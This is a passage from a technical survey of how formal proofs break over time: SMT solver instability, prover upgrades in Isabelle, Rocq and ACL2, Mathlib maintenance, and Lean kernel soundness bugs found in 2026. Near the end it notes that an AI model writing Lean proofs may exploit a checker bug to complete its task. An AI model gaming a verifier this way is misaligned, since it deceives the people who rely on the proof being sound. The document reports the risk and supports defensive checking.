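The researchers tested eight versions of Z3, released between 2015 and 2023. The three Dafny projects became less stable on newer versions, with a marked drop in stability between Z3 4.8.5 (June 2019) and 4.8.8 (May 2020). Across all six projects, 285 queries were stable under 4.8.5 and unstable under 4.8.8.

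Z3's developers had made 1,453 changes, or *commits*, between the two versions. The researchers used bisection to find the commit that made each query unstable. They tested a version halfway between the two, kept the half of the commits in which the query became unstable, and repeated this until one commit remained. This takes about 11 steps, since 2¹¹ (2,048) is more than 1,453.

Two commits accounted for 192 of the 285 queries, or 67%. The first sorted the parts of disjunctions, and the second changed the sorting order. Together they added 26 lines and deleted 5. Both orders are logically correct, but the queries came from projects whose developers had adjusted their code until it passed under the old order. Z3's developers independently identified the same two commits while investigating failures in F* and have since merged a fix.

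A small share of unstable queries can still make an upgrade difficult. Take the 155 unstable queries in the first version of VeriBetrKV, and suppose that each has a 90% chance of passing after an upgrade, independently of the others. The chance that all of them pass is

0.9¹⁵⁵ ≈ 0.00000008

or about 1 in 12 million. For an even chance of a clean upgrade, each query would have to pass about 99.6% of the time, well above the study's threshold for "stable". The 90% is only an illustration, and real failures are not independent, since one commit can affect dozens of queries. But the expected number of failures, 15.5, does not depend on independence.

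Solver upgrades still break proofs. Shah and colleagues report that when Verus moved from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0 in 2026, proofs broke in its standard library, its tests and six projects that use it. They also ran Z3 5.3.0 on 11,674 Dafny queries from Komodo and VeriBetrKV. It solved 98.0% within a minute, leaving roughly 230 failures in projects that had passed with earlier versions.

### Making queries more stable

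The developers of vWasm kept their queries stable by hand. They switched off Z3's solver for non-linear arithmetic (such as products of two variables), limited how far it could unfold recursive definitions, and used few "for every" statements, whose patterns they chose themselves. They also avoided lemmas that F* automatically adds to every query. For the hardest proofs, they simplified the formulas step by step before F* sent them to the solver. Only 4 of their 1,755 queries were unstable, but Zhou and colleagues doubt that many projects can do this much manual work.

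Restricting the logic may also help. Serval, the tool behind the smaller version of Komodo, accepts only programs whose loops have fixed limits, which keeps its queries in a part of logic where a solver can always decide the answer in principle. For the features that both versions have, 0.5% of the Serval queries were unstable, compared with 4.3% of the Dafny queries. The two versions differ in other ways, so the restriction may not explain the whole gap.

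A later tool, SHAKE, automates part of the vWasm approach by removing irrelevant axioms. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024), in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, first examined which statements Z3 had used in successful proofs. In a typical query, 96% to 99.9% of the statements were unnecessary. When the researchers deleted the unused statements from 545 unstable queries, 78.3% of them became stable.

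This deletion requires a finished proof, so SHAKE instead estimates relevance from the symbols that statements share. For the gate, the goal mentions `count` and the limit. SHAKE first selects the axioms that mention either symbol, then those that share a symbol with the axioms just selected, and so on. An axiom's distance from the goal is the round in which SHAKE selects it. In a "for every" axiom, SHAKE considers only the pattern's symbols until all of them have appeared. Finally, SHAKE deletes every axiom beyond a chosen distance.

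With SHAKE, 29.7% of the unstable queries became stable on Z3, and 98.9% of a sample of stable ones stayed stable. On cvc5, another widely used solver, 41.3% of unstable queries became stable, but from a different selection of queries. In these tests, the distance limit came from an earlier successful proof of the same query. Setting the limit this way suits maintenance, where a proof used to work, but not new code. SHAKE stabilized none of vWasm's four unstable queries, probably because vWasm's developers had already removed most irrelevant axioms by hand.

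*Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results for one method of rewriting queries into a standard form. Such rewriting seems a more direct remedy because it should remove differences in names and order. The method reduced instability by 20% on one project's queries but increased it by 76% on another's and by 4% overall.

Cazamariposas instead diagnoses individual queries. It takes one variant that succeeds and one that fails, and compares how often the solver used each "for every" statement. Failing queries either return a quick "unknown" or time out. In the older Dafny and F* queries, the solver created a median of 4,587 instances of these statements before a quick "unknown", compared with 270,396 before a timeout. Cazamariposas therefore adds missing instances after a quick "unknown". After a timeout, it removes a statement that the solver uses too often, or replaces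 it with just the instances that the proof needs. These repairs are safe because removing a statement cannot make a false goal provable.

Cazamariposas tests up to ten single edits, then up to ten pairs. It stabilised 431 of 615 unstable queries (70%), including 375 with a single edit. In one Verus proof, the cause was the definition of an unrelated function in another package, which a developer would have had little reason to suspect. Hiding that definition solved the problem. However, the tool edits the query, not the program, so the developer still has to make a corresponding change in the source code, which may not always be possible.

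### Is instability inherent?

No procedure can prove every correct program, so solvers must rely on rules of thumb that sometimes fail. In their paper on SHAKE, Zhou and colleagues attribute instability to this limit. If they are right, simpler or shorter queries can reduce instability but not eliminate it.

Cebeci and colleagues accept that solvers need rules of thumb, but they conjecture that most of the instability verification tools encounter comes from fixable engineering problems. They studied 11 unstable queries in detail and traced six to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to Z3 handling patterns differently from how tool developers expected. Three patches to Z3 fixed all six bug-related cases.

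One of the unsuitable settings affected a Dafny proof about powers of two. To compute 2⁶⁴ from a recursive definition, Z3 had to unfold the definition 64 times, but Dafny's limit allowed only 32. The proof sometimes succeeded anyway because Z3 could reuse steps from smaller powers if it handled them in the right order. Doubling the limit made the proof stable.

Eleven queries are a small sample, and the researchers chose them partly because they were puzzling or fairly simple. Each took several days of expert work. Their next study, *A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026), provides stronger evidence. It examined how Z3 counts the steps it takes to derive an expression, known as the expression's depth. Z3 stops creating instances beyond a set depth. But it could sometimes reach the same expression by a shorter or a longer route, so the depth it recorded depended on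 the order of the search. The researchers changed Z3 to keep the smallest depth it finds, and the change became part of version 5.0 in July 2026.

They tested the change on 5,500 variants of 55 queries from the Mariposa collection. The number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, and the number of queries that fluctuated between success and "unknown" fell from 27 to 4. Timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779. These results support the conjecture for quick failures, but Cazamariposas had classified 447 of the 545 unstable Dafny and F* queries as timeouts. It is still an open question whether that larger group is mostly fixable.

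Instability also occurs outside program verifiers. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) reports instability in both Z3 and cvc5 on shuffled queries from other bug-finding tools and from a solver competition. Running times varied more, relative to their average, for queries that took longer. This fits the view that instability comes with difficult problems, but a bug that causes long, unnecessary searches would also make running times both long and variable.

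Solver developers may also have had too little incentive to work on stability. In 2025, Shah, Zhou and colleagues proposed in *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* that the main solver competition reward stability. They noted that instability was still common despite tools such as SHAKE and Cazamariposas.

### Keeping an old solver

Many teams avoid upgrade failures by *pinning* the solver, which means keeping their tool on one exact version of it. Dafny stayed on Z3 4.8.5 for years because newer versions did worse on many of its test cases (*Why do I need to keep using an old version of Z3?*). Its developers moved to Z3 4.12.1 with Dafny 4.0, announced in March 2023 (Dafny 2023). F* kept Z3 4.8.5, a 2019 release, even longer. It was still the default in January 2025, with 4.13.3 as an option (*FStarLang/FStar v2025.01.07*, 2025).

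With a pinned solver, an unchanged query normally gives the same result each time, at least if the settings are the same and the proof does not finish close to its time limit. Teams can also choose when to deal with an upgrade. But pinning does not protect them from their own edits, because renaming a variable or adding an axiom produces a new query, which may fail on the pinned solver too.

A team that pins its solver version also misses improvements, including fixes for bugs that could make the solver accept a false proof. A team that stays on Z3 4.x does not get the 2026 stability fix unless someone adapts it for the older version. Z3 changes quickly. The Z3 Theorem Prover Project's *an efficient SMT solver library* lists 13 releases between February and November 2026.

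Someone also has to keep the old version available. According to van Dijk, in *doc*, one software distribution dropped its old Z3 versions except for specific ones it had to keep for F*. MacPorts likewise has a separate copy of Z3, *z3-fstar*, just for F*.

The longer a team waits to upgrade its solver, the more changes it faces at once, as the PikeOS team did with its frozen code. A developer who posts as seebees made this point in a request to Dafny's maintainers, adding that no single version of Z3 seemed to suit every project. seebees proposed letting developers choose an older solver for particular proofs, so that the rest could use a newer one. This would make upgrades easier, but the project would depend on several solvers.

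Switching to another solver is difficult because verification tools and their users have tuned their queries to Z3. In the Mariposa study, cvc5 solved only about 14% of the queries from the Dafny version of Komodo, even after the researchers had converted them to a format it could read.

Shah and colleagues suggest that a verification tool could instead include its own small solver, which the tool's developers would change only when they chose to. Their solver, Sundance, has 13,612 lines of code, compared with 519,367 for Z3. On Verus queries not used during its development, Sundance solved 90.2% within a minute, and Z3 solved 99.8%. The comparison favours Z3, since every query came from a project that had already passed with it. For each query it solves, Sundance also produces a proof that a separate program can check. A team that stored these proofs could, in principle, upgrade the solver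 and recheck every unchanged query without searching for its proof again.

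## Isabelle, Rocq and ACL2: prover releases that break old proofs

A proof script spells out many steps that an SMT solver would have to find by itself. But it also cites library lemmas by name and leaves routine steps to automatic commands, and a new release of the proof assistant can change those lemmas or commands.

### Why a working script fails

Luan, Sanan and colleagues, in *Why the Proof Fails in Different Versions of Theorem Provers*, give an example from the Archive of Formal Proofs, the public collection of Isabelle proofs. One step in a proof about a sequence of numbers *X* ends like this:

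```
"⋀n. X (Suc n) < c + max 0 ((X n - c)/2)"
by auto
```

The first line states that each number in the sequence is less than *c* plus the larger of two values, 0 and half the distance from *c* to the previous number. The command `auto` simplifies the goal and searches for a proof. This worked in Isabelle2021. For the next release, Isabelle2021-1, the library's developers turned several facts about `max` into *simplification rules*, which `auto` applies without instructions from the user. One such fact is that the larger of *a* and *b* is *a* if *b* < *a*. The new rules are correct, but here they sent the simplification in an unhelpful direction. The simplifier doesn't go back and try another route, so the proof failed. Changing one word repairs it:

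```
by blast
```

The command `blast` searches for a proof without using the simplification rules. The repair is short, but finding the cause can take a long time because Isabelle has thousands of these rules.

Other failures involve names. Isabelle's developers renamed an option called `hide_lams` to `opaque_lifting`, and scripts that used the old name stopped working. Names that Isabelle generates are also unreliable, so the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Entry Submission* page forbids names such as `xa` in new entries.

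Additions to a library can also break old proofs. In Isabelle2023, one library file began to import another that defines the symbol ≈. An older proof already used that symbol with a different meaning, so its statements became ambiguous and Isabelle rejected them.

### What broke between Isabelle releases

To see how common each problem is, Luan and colleagues took the archive as it stood at three releases (2021, 2021-1 and 2022) and ran each version on every later release up to 2023. When a proof step failed, their program recorded the error, told Isabelle to accept the current goal without proof, and continued, so it could find several errors in one file.

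It found 12,079 errors in more than 10 million lines. But these lines come from three versions of the same growing archive, so the total probably includes many broken proofs more than once. The figures for upgrades by a single release are easier to interpret:

| Upgrade | Lines in the archive | Errors | Lines per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2021-1 | 3.22 million | 3,007 | 1,072 |
| 2021-1 to 2022 | 3.60 million | 2,116 | 1,702 |
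| 2022 to 2023 | 3.95 million | 1,886 | 2,092 |

In the full set, 59% of the errors were proof commands that Isabelle could not interpret, usually because they cited something that no longer existed. Missing facts alone accounted for half of all errors. Another 26% were commands that Isabelle could interpret but that no longer proved the goal, as with `auto` above. In 7%, Isabelle could no longer interpret a mathematical expression. The rest included failed imports and errors in code that users had written to extend Isabelle.

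The researchers then looked for the causes. A program identified 6,562 of them, mainly by matching old and new names, and the researchers examined 418 of the remaining errors by hand. They combined these with a similar proportion of the automatic results to estimate the overall distribution:

| Cause | Errors in the sample of 890 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something renamed or moved | 341 | 38% |
| Same concept, expressed differently | 277 | 31% |
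| Changes to Isabelle's program code | 103 | 12% |
| Changes to automatic reasoning | 62 | 7% |
| Conflicting or missing imports | 50 | 6% |
| Reorganised modules | 23 | 3% |
| Changed meaning of a concept | 23 | 3% |
| Unknown | 11 | 1% |

Only about 3% of the errors occurred because a concept's meaning had changed. In one case, a graph library began to count a node's connections with natural numbers instead of integers. A proof that breaks during an upgrade is therefore seldom a reason to doubt the theorem, but someone still has to check.

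The most common repair, at 36%, was to adapt the script to new names, a new argument order or similar changes of form. In 22% of cases, adjusting the command that finishes a goal was enough, as in the `blast` example. But 21% required new definitions or new proofs. This share is much larger than 3% because a concept can keep its meaning and still need a new proof when the library expresses it differently.

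Isabelle's tool Sledgehammer can do some of this work. It passes a goal to external provers and uses their results to suggest a proof command. It repaired 5% of the proof errors it was tried on for the upgrade to Isabelle 2021-1, 20% for 2022 and 54% for 2023. Luan and colleagues suggest that the rate rose partly because Sledgehammer had improved and partly because the errors differed between releases.

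### Who repairs the Archive of Formal Proofs

The researchers could study real repairs because the archive's maintainers had already made them. Tobias Nipkow and seL4's Gerwin Klein founded the archive in 2004. It had 709 entries when Klein announced the version for Isabelle2022. By 2025 it had 929 entries and 5.3 million lines, according to *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, a set of slides by Eberl, one of the archive's editors.

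The archive has a stable version, which works with the current Isabelle release, and a development version, which follows Isabelle's daily changes. Whenever someone changes Isabelle or an entry, a server reruns all but the slowest proofs. When a proof fails, the rule according to Eberl is "If you break it, you have to fix it", usually within a week or two. So a developer who renames a library lemma also corrects the entries that use it.

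Isabelle releases come out about every nine months. In the weeks before a release, developers avoid large changes and get everything working. A few days after it, Klein publishes a matching version of the archive. The maintainers freeze that version, allowing only new entries and changes to descriptive information.

Authors must agree to maintain their entries or nominate someone else to do so. According to the submission page, Isabelle's developers can help but lack the resources to maintain the whole archive. *Reliably Reproducing Machine-Checked Proofs with the Coq Platform* (2022) notes that, in practice, these developers make most of the repairs when a change to Isabelle breaks an entry. Eberl thinks it is unrealistic to expect authors to keep up with Isabelle indefinitely.

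Under this arrangement, the person who knows what changed makes the repair. It also shows developers how a proposed change affects users, which *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) calls a "reality check". But even a small improvement to Isabelle can mean repairing many entries, and Eberl acknowledges that this may discourage innovation. Checking the entries also takes a lot of computing. By 2024, a run without the slow entries often took one to two hours on a powerful server. Spread over eight machines, a run that leaves out only the very slowest entries takes about 45 minutes.

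Proofs outside the archive don't get this help. Eberl says they soon stop working unless a company or a large research group maintains them, as with seL4. He says Jeremy Avigad's proof of the prime number theorem was lost this way. Rocq's libraries are more scattered. Rocq's developers normally update only the projects in their own test suite, and the maintainers of its general package archive do little updating.

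In *Is truth futureproof?*, Martens, Tosch and colleagues (2026) report that several proofs from five to ten years ago no longer ran as downloaded. They do not say how many they tried. They also point out that the main programming-language conferences have reviewers run such proofs only once, around the time of publication.

The future of the Isabelle archive is uncertain. Nipkow and Lawrence Paulson, two of Isabelle's leading developers, have retired, and Eberl expects Nipkow's group in Munich, which hosts the test servers, to close soon. He suggests a non-profit organisation supported by companies that use Isabelle, but the details were still undecided in 2025. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive for Lean that AI maintains.

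### One redefinition in Coq 8.7

In version 8.7 of Coq, as Rocq was then called, a change to one definition broke 18 proofs in the standard library. *Adapting Proof Automation to Adapt Proofs* (Ringer, Yazdani and colleagues, 2018) describes the change, which was to the function that converts integers to real numbers. The old definition converted a positive integer to a natural number and then to a real number. The new definition converts it directly and gives the same result.

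The developer who made the change proved a lemma, `INR_IPR`, which states that both routes give the same number. One of the broken proofs had failed at this line:

```
rewrite Pos2Nat.inj_sub by trivial.
```

It worked again after the developer added the lemma:

```
rewrite <- 3!INR_IPR, Pos2Nat.inj_sub by trivial.
```

The addition changes three expressions from the new form back to the old one, so the original step applies. The developer then made 12 more commits to repair projects in a collection that the Coq team maintains. Other users had to work out for themselves what had changed and how to fix it.

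Ringer and colleagues built a prototype, PUMPKIN PATCH, to reduce this duplicated work. A person repairs one proof, and the tool compares the old and new versions to derive a *patch*, a small proof that can help repair others. They tried it on a change in CompCert's definition of machine integers, from 0 ≤ *i* < *m* to −1 < *i* < *m*. The two conditions are equivalent for whole numbers, but the change still broke proofs. From one repaired proof, the tool derived a proof that the new condition implies the old one. After the researchers made this patch available to Coq's automation, a second proof worked again.

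The prototype handled only simple changes, and the researchers had to modify some proofs before they could use it. Their example repair also relied on `omega`, a command for arithmetic. Coq's developers later removed `omega` in favour of `lia`, according to the Rocq Prover release notes for version 8.14, so the repair would need changes to work on a newer release.

### ACL2: keeping proofs running or reviving them later

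ACL2 users guide the prover with hints and with rules for rewriting expressions. *Proof Robustness in ACL2* (Smith, 2021) draws on 20 years of work with ACL2 at universities and companies, including the chip maker AMD. The community's shared library has more than 9,400 files and 170,000 theorems. Before a change enters the shared version, a server must successfully rerun the proofs that depend on it. Rechecking the whole library takes a few hours even with about 100 processor cores.

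In the abstract for the talk *Proof Robustness in ACL2* (2021), Smith says that keeping a "live" proof working is usually easy, but reviving a "dead" one after years of changes can be very hard. When a proof that worked yesterday fails today, little has changed, so the cause is often obvious. After hundreds of changes to the prover and its libraries, the failure could have many causes. A team that has frozen its code would face the same problem when reviving its proofs.

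Smith recommends avoiding hints that depend on details likely to change. For example, a hint for "Subgoal 2.3.4" may apply to the wrong subgoal if a new release divides the proof differently. It is safer to attach the hint to the whole goal or replace it with a general rule. Files should also import as few libraries as possible, since a change in a library cannot break a proof that doesn't use it.

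The claim about live and dead proofs is based on experience. Smith gives no repair times and doesn't compare maintained proofs with abandoned ones. The ACL2 community has kept a very large library running while accepting 10 to 20 changes a day, which supports the part about live proofs. But ACL2's developers also drop proposed changes that would break too many proofs. Repair work alone therefore understates the burden of compatibility, because users also go without some improvements.

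The Isabelle study allows a partial check of the second half. For the 2021 archive, Luan and colleagues found 3,007 errors on the next release, 2,050 new ones on Isabelle2022 and another 1,353 on Isabelle2023. Someone who skipped the two intermediate releases would therefore have faced up to

3,007 + 2,050 + 1,353 = 6,410

errors at once. Upgrading one release at a time produced 7,009 errors in total, although the archive was also growing. Waiting does not seem to create more errors, then, so if late repair is harder, the main reason is probably that each error is harder to diagnose. The comparison is rough, because the researchers' program skipped the rest of a goal after an error and could have missed later problems there. No one in these studies measured how long early and late repairs took.

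### Reusing old proof attempts

Why3, a verification platform that can call many provers, reduces repair work by storing how each proof succeeded. It turns a program and its specification into separate goals. For each goal, a *session* file records the steps the user applied, such as splitting the goal into cases, and the provers Why3 called.

Suppose the gate program also counts the day's visitors, and an engineer extends the invariant to require that this total is never less than *n*. Every goal about *enter* and *leave* now contains the new condition, so the old results no longer apply. But the old method of splitting into the cases *n* < 50 and *n* = 50 and calling Z3 on each may well still work.

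Why3 first matches new goals with identical old ones, then pairs the rest by similarity. It reruns the old method on each changed goal, so a poor match wastes time but cannot make Why3 accept an unproved goal. Bobot, Filliâtre and colleagues used this technique to keep more than a hundred verified programs up to date as Why3 and its library changed (*Preserving user proofs across specification changes*, 2014). They report that it also helps with prover upgrades, including upgrades to the SMT solvers that Why3 calls.

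### Rechecking only the affected proofs

Detecting failures early requires frequent checks, which can be slow. *Proof Engineering for Large-Scale Verification Projects* (Celik, 2019) presents iCoq, which rechecks only the proofs a change could affect, a method known as *regression proof selection*. iCoq records which definitions and lemmas each proof uses, along with a short fingerprint of each item. After an edit, it compares fingerprints to find what changed, then uses the recorded links to find everything that depends on it.

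A proof that uses a lemma normally depends only on the lemma's statement. If someone rewrites the lemma's proof but not its statement, iCoq rechecks only that proof. Edits to comments trigger no proof checks.

Celik tested iCoq on 24 successive versions of each of three large projects: Flocq, a library for floating-point arithmetic; UniMath, a library of mathematics; and Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems. The table compares iCoq with the standard Coq tools on a test server that starts afresh each time and on a developer's computer, where the standard tools can already skip unchanged files.

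| Project | Share of proofs rechecked | Speed-up on a test server | Speed-up on a developer's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flocq | 9.6% | 2.9 times | 1.1 times |
| UniMath | 4.8% | 3.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Verdi | 6.8% | 9.6 times | 2.6 times |

For Verdi, the total time on the test server fell from about nine hours to 56 minutes. The savings varied greatly between edits. One edit required rechecking only 2 of 2,750 proofs, and checking took 149 seconds instead of 1,352. Another affected 1,693 of 2,697 proofs, and checking took 1,178 seconds instead of 1,360. A later version, piCoq, also checks proofs in parallel. With four jobs, it was up to 28.6 times faster than checking everything in sequence.

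iCoq can miss a failure, however. It does not track changes to proof commands that users have defined themselves, so it may skip a proof that such a change has broken. It also assumes that Coq's standard library stays the same, which is reasonable for daily edits but not for an upgrade. After a new release of the proof assistant, a team still has to rerun every proof.

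## Lean and Mathlib: changing definitions and bugs in the proof checker

Rerunning a proof shows only whether the checker accepts it today. The theorem may no longer mean what it once did because someone has changed a definition it uses, or the proof may be invalid but accepted because the checker has a bug. Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, offers recent evidence on both problems.

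### How Mathlib copes with constant change

Lean users started Mathlib, the language's shared library of mathematics, in 2017. It had 1.9 million lines when Baanen, Ballard and colleagues described how they maintain it in *Growing Mathlib* (2025). By October 2026 it had 2.5 million lines, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

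Contributors often rename lemmas, which would break the projects that use them, so Mathlib keeps the old name working for several months and Lean shows a warning with the new name. Renamed files need a different solution, because Lean reads a project's imports before it can issue such warnings. The maintainers leave a file under the old name that people can still import. Renaming and moving were the most common cause of errors in the Isabelle archive, so these measures probably prevent many failures. They don't help a project that waits longer than the grace period to upgrade.

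Mathlib also uses *linters*, programs that look for known problems in code. In 2025 it had 26 that examine each command, plus 10 from other packages, and 17 that examine the finished library. One warns if a command that needs the goal in an exact form follows `simp`, Lean's simplification command. This guards against the kind of failure that new simplification rules caused in Isabelle. Another finds unclosed sections. When someone moves code between files, an unclosed section can add conditions to later theorems and so change what they state.

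People also review every proposed change. *Growing mathlib* (Rothgang, 2025) counts 26 maintainers, who make the final decision, and 54 reviewers, who can recommend approval. Reviewers had approved 1,659 of 4,986 merged changes before a maintainer did. About 1,500 proposed changes were open in 2025, and the paper calls review a bottleneck. To save reviewers' time, a program lists the renamed lemmas and changed imports in each proposed change, and a dashboard shows how long each one has been waiting.

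The largest change so far was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is in practice a different language. Mario Carneiro wrote a tool that translated as much as it could, and a small group rebuilt the common proof commands. Starting in late 2022, the community ported about a million lines in ten months, or roughly a dozen files a day. The port went so quickly partly because contributors postponed some of the work. Where they could not translate something faithfully, they used a workaround and left a "porting note". Mathlib had well over 5,000 of these notes when the port ended in 2023, and about 1,500 two years later.

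Such postponed work is a form of *technical debt*. Every week, a script counts the remaining porting notes, the workarounds for newer Lean versions and the settings that restore old behaviour. Baanen and colleagues warn that people may focus on the debt the script counts and neglect the rest. Lean's monthly releases also keep adding debt. Mathlib's maintainers test against daily builds to prepare for each release.

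### A theorem with the same text and a different meaning

Suppose the gate's main theorem were written in Lean like this:

```
def limit : Nat := 50

theorem never_overfull (ops : List Op) :
    count (run ops) ≤ limit
```

The theorem states that no list of operations brings the recorded number of people in the room above `limit`. If someone changes `limit` from 50 to 60, the text of the theorem stays the same, and the proof still passes provided the program uses the same definition and the proof doesn't depend on the exact number. But the theorem now guarantees only that the recorded number never exceeds 60.

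*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an extreme example in which one added line makes + stand for multiplication, after which Lean accepts the theorem 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's official checking tools reported no error, because the theorem now means 1 × 0 = 0, which is true.

Definitions also change for good reasons. Before August 2026, Lean treated floating-point numbers as an opaque type, so nobody could prove how their arithmetic worked. Version 4.33.0 of Lean (2026) defined them through a logical model, and users can now prove that 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic. The wording of older theorems about the type is unchanged, but they now refer to numbers with defined behaviour.

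Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, present a tool that tells reviewers when a theorem they approved may have changed its meaning. It works on *elaborated* statements, in which Lean has replaced the notation and filled in everything the author left implicit. ProofPatch computes a fingerprint for each statement and each definition, and combines them with this formula:

*R*(*d*) = *H*(*F*(*d*), {(*u*, *R*(*u*)) : *u* ∈ *D*(*d*)})

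Here *F*(*d*) is the fingerprint of a theorem or definition *d* on its own, *D*(*d*) is the set of project definitions it mentions, and *H* is a function that turns its inputs into one short code. The formula uses *R* again for each definition in *D*(*d*), so *R*(*d*) depends on every layer of definitions beneath *d*. Changing `limit` from 50 to 60 changes *R*(`limit`), and therefore also *R*(`never_overfull`). The tool leaves proofs out of the fingerprint because Lean rechecks them anyway.

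When a reviewer approves or rejects a theorem, ProofPatch stores the decision with the fingerprints and an informal version of the statement. If a fingerprint later changes, ProofPatch uses Lean to check whether the old and new versions are *definitionally equal*, meaning that Lean can confirm they are the same by unfolding definitions and computing. If Lean cannot confirm this, the decision goes back to the reviewer. Reviewers can also lock a statement or definition, and ProofPatch then blocks any patch that changes it.

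The tool can also test whether a theorem needs its conditions. Che and colleagues use the example of a function `clamp`, which forces a number *x* into the range from *lo* to *hi* by returning max(*lo*, min(*hi*, *x*)). One theorem states that the result never exceeds *hi* if *lo* ≤ *hi*. If this condition is removed, the tool finds a counterexample with *lo* = 1, *hi* = 0 and *x* = 1, where the result is 1. Another theorem states that, under the same condition, the result is never below *lo*. Here the condition is unnecessary, so the reviewer rejects the theorem.

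A colleague then changes the function to min(*hi*, max(*lo*, *x*)). The results differ only when *lo* is greater than *hi*, and every proof still passes. ProofPatch blocks the change because the reviewer had locked the definition, and it sends six of the seven stored decisions back for review. Che and colleagues write that all six still stand. But under the new definition, the lower bound needs the condition and the upper bound no longer does, so the reviewer's reason for rejecting the second theorem no longer applies.

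### How well ProofPatch detects changes

Che and colleagues tested ProofPatch on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of Mathlib files. They created an artificial review decision for every theorem, 12,898 in all, and compared the tool with simpler methods. They counted a decision as missed if the theorem's statement or a definition it depends on had changed and the method did not send the decision back.

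| Method | Sent back | Needlessly | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the theorem's text | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| Also compare the text of all definitions it names, directly or indirectly | 308 | 237 | 47 |
| Also compare the surrounding commands | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| Review every theorem in a changed file | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
| ProofPatch | 118 | 0 | 0 |

The two zeros for ProofPatch follow from the design of the test, which used the tool's own standard, definitional equality, to decide what counts as a change. Some of the 118 decisions did not need another look, including 27 that came from a commit that altered a setting above one definition. Lean then built the definition differently, but the old and new versions are provably equivalent, so the theorems still state the same facts. The comparison does show that text is a poor guide to whether a theorem has changed, since 78 of the 118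 theorems had the same text as before.

The automatic tests of statements are usually right when they flag a problem, but they miss most problems. Che and colleagues ran them on 1,527 statements that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their informal versions. The tests flagged 47 statements for counterexamples or contradictory conditions, 45 of them correctly. When unnecessary conditions also counted, they flagged 85, 75 of them correctly. These correct flags covered only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which a person has to notice.

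Upgrades are a bigger limitation for long-lived projects. ProofPatch ties each decision on a file to exact versions of Lean and all packages. If any of these versions changes, every decision on the file goes back to the reviewer and every lock fails. The same happens when someone edits another project file that the file imports. The study checked both versions of each file against one fixed version of Mathlib, so its figures leave out this work. A team that adopts every monthly Lean release would have to review all its statements every month.

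### The kernel bugs of July and August 2026

Lean's developers call the small program that checks finished proofs the *kernel*, which is unrelated to operating-system kernels such as seL4. The proof commands that people use can contain errors without doing harm, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs. A *soundness bug* in the kernel is more serious because it allows a proof of a false statement, which can then be used to prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction.

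According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper about an independent checker, nobody ever reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. The developers extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly to make it faster, and introduced some soundness bugs. In 2026 AI models began to find more. On 22 July, the developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and according to Lean's release notes, such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

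Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds one when it is odd. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Users can define new types of data, such as lists or trees, and one type can contain another. For such nested types, the kernel generated a helper type. If part of the original definition did not appear in the helper type's data, the kernel never checked that part, so a malformed expression there could go undetected.

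Lean's normal input route would have caught the malformed expression, but the false proof used a *metaprogram*, a program that builds Lean definitions and proofs, to pass the definition straight to the kernel. The bug was more serious than the one before it because it also affected *comparator*, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.2. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short example on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

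The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and an expression in the proof exploited both bugs. The nanoda bug had been fixed about a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

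Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used AI models to search the kernel for further faults. The developers fixed a first group in version 4.33.0, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of these. The notes for version 4.34.0 of Lean, released in September, describe three more ways to prove a contradiction:

- The kernel's test for equality can fail to recognise that two expressions are equal. It may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored confirmed equalities in groups, so it would accept A = C if it had already tested the other two pairs. A proof could exploit the fact that the answer depended on the order of the questions. An OpenAI agent built two such proofs, and nanoda rejected both.
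- One function checks whether an expression is a logical statement. In some unclear cases it answered "no" when it should have rejected the expression, and the kernel then skipped a safeguard. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
- Lean's *runtime*, the code that supports a Lean program while it runs, counts how often a program refers to each object in memory. The counter had only 32 bits, so it could wrap round after about 4.3 billion references, much as the gate's one-byte counter would after 255. Lean could then release memory that was still in use. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a false proof.

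Another fault was outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking an absurdly short proof as correct because of a bug in how the runtime cut up text. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

There is no sign that these bugs affected proofs written in good faith. The three faults fixed in September require deliberately constructed input, according to the release notes, and the Collatz bug required a metaprogram that bypassed normal checks. Neither the postmortem nor the notes mention an earlier theorem that depended on any of them. Proofs written by language models call for more caution, because a model may exploit a bug to complete its task. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) therefore recommends extra tests for AI-generated Lean code. It adds that nobody had yet run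 them systematically on the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

### Rechecking with several kernels

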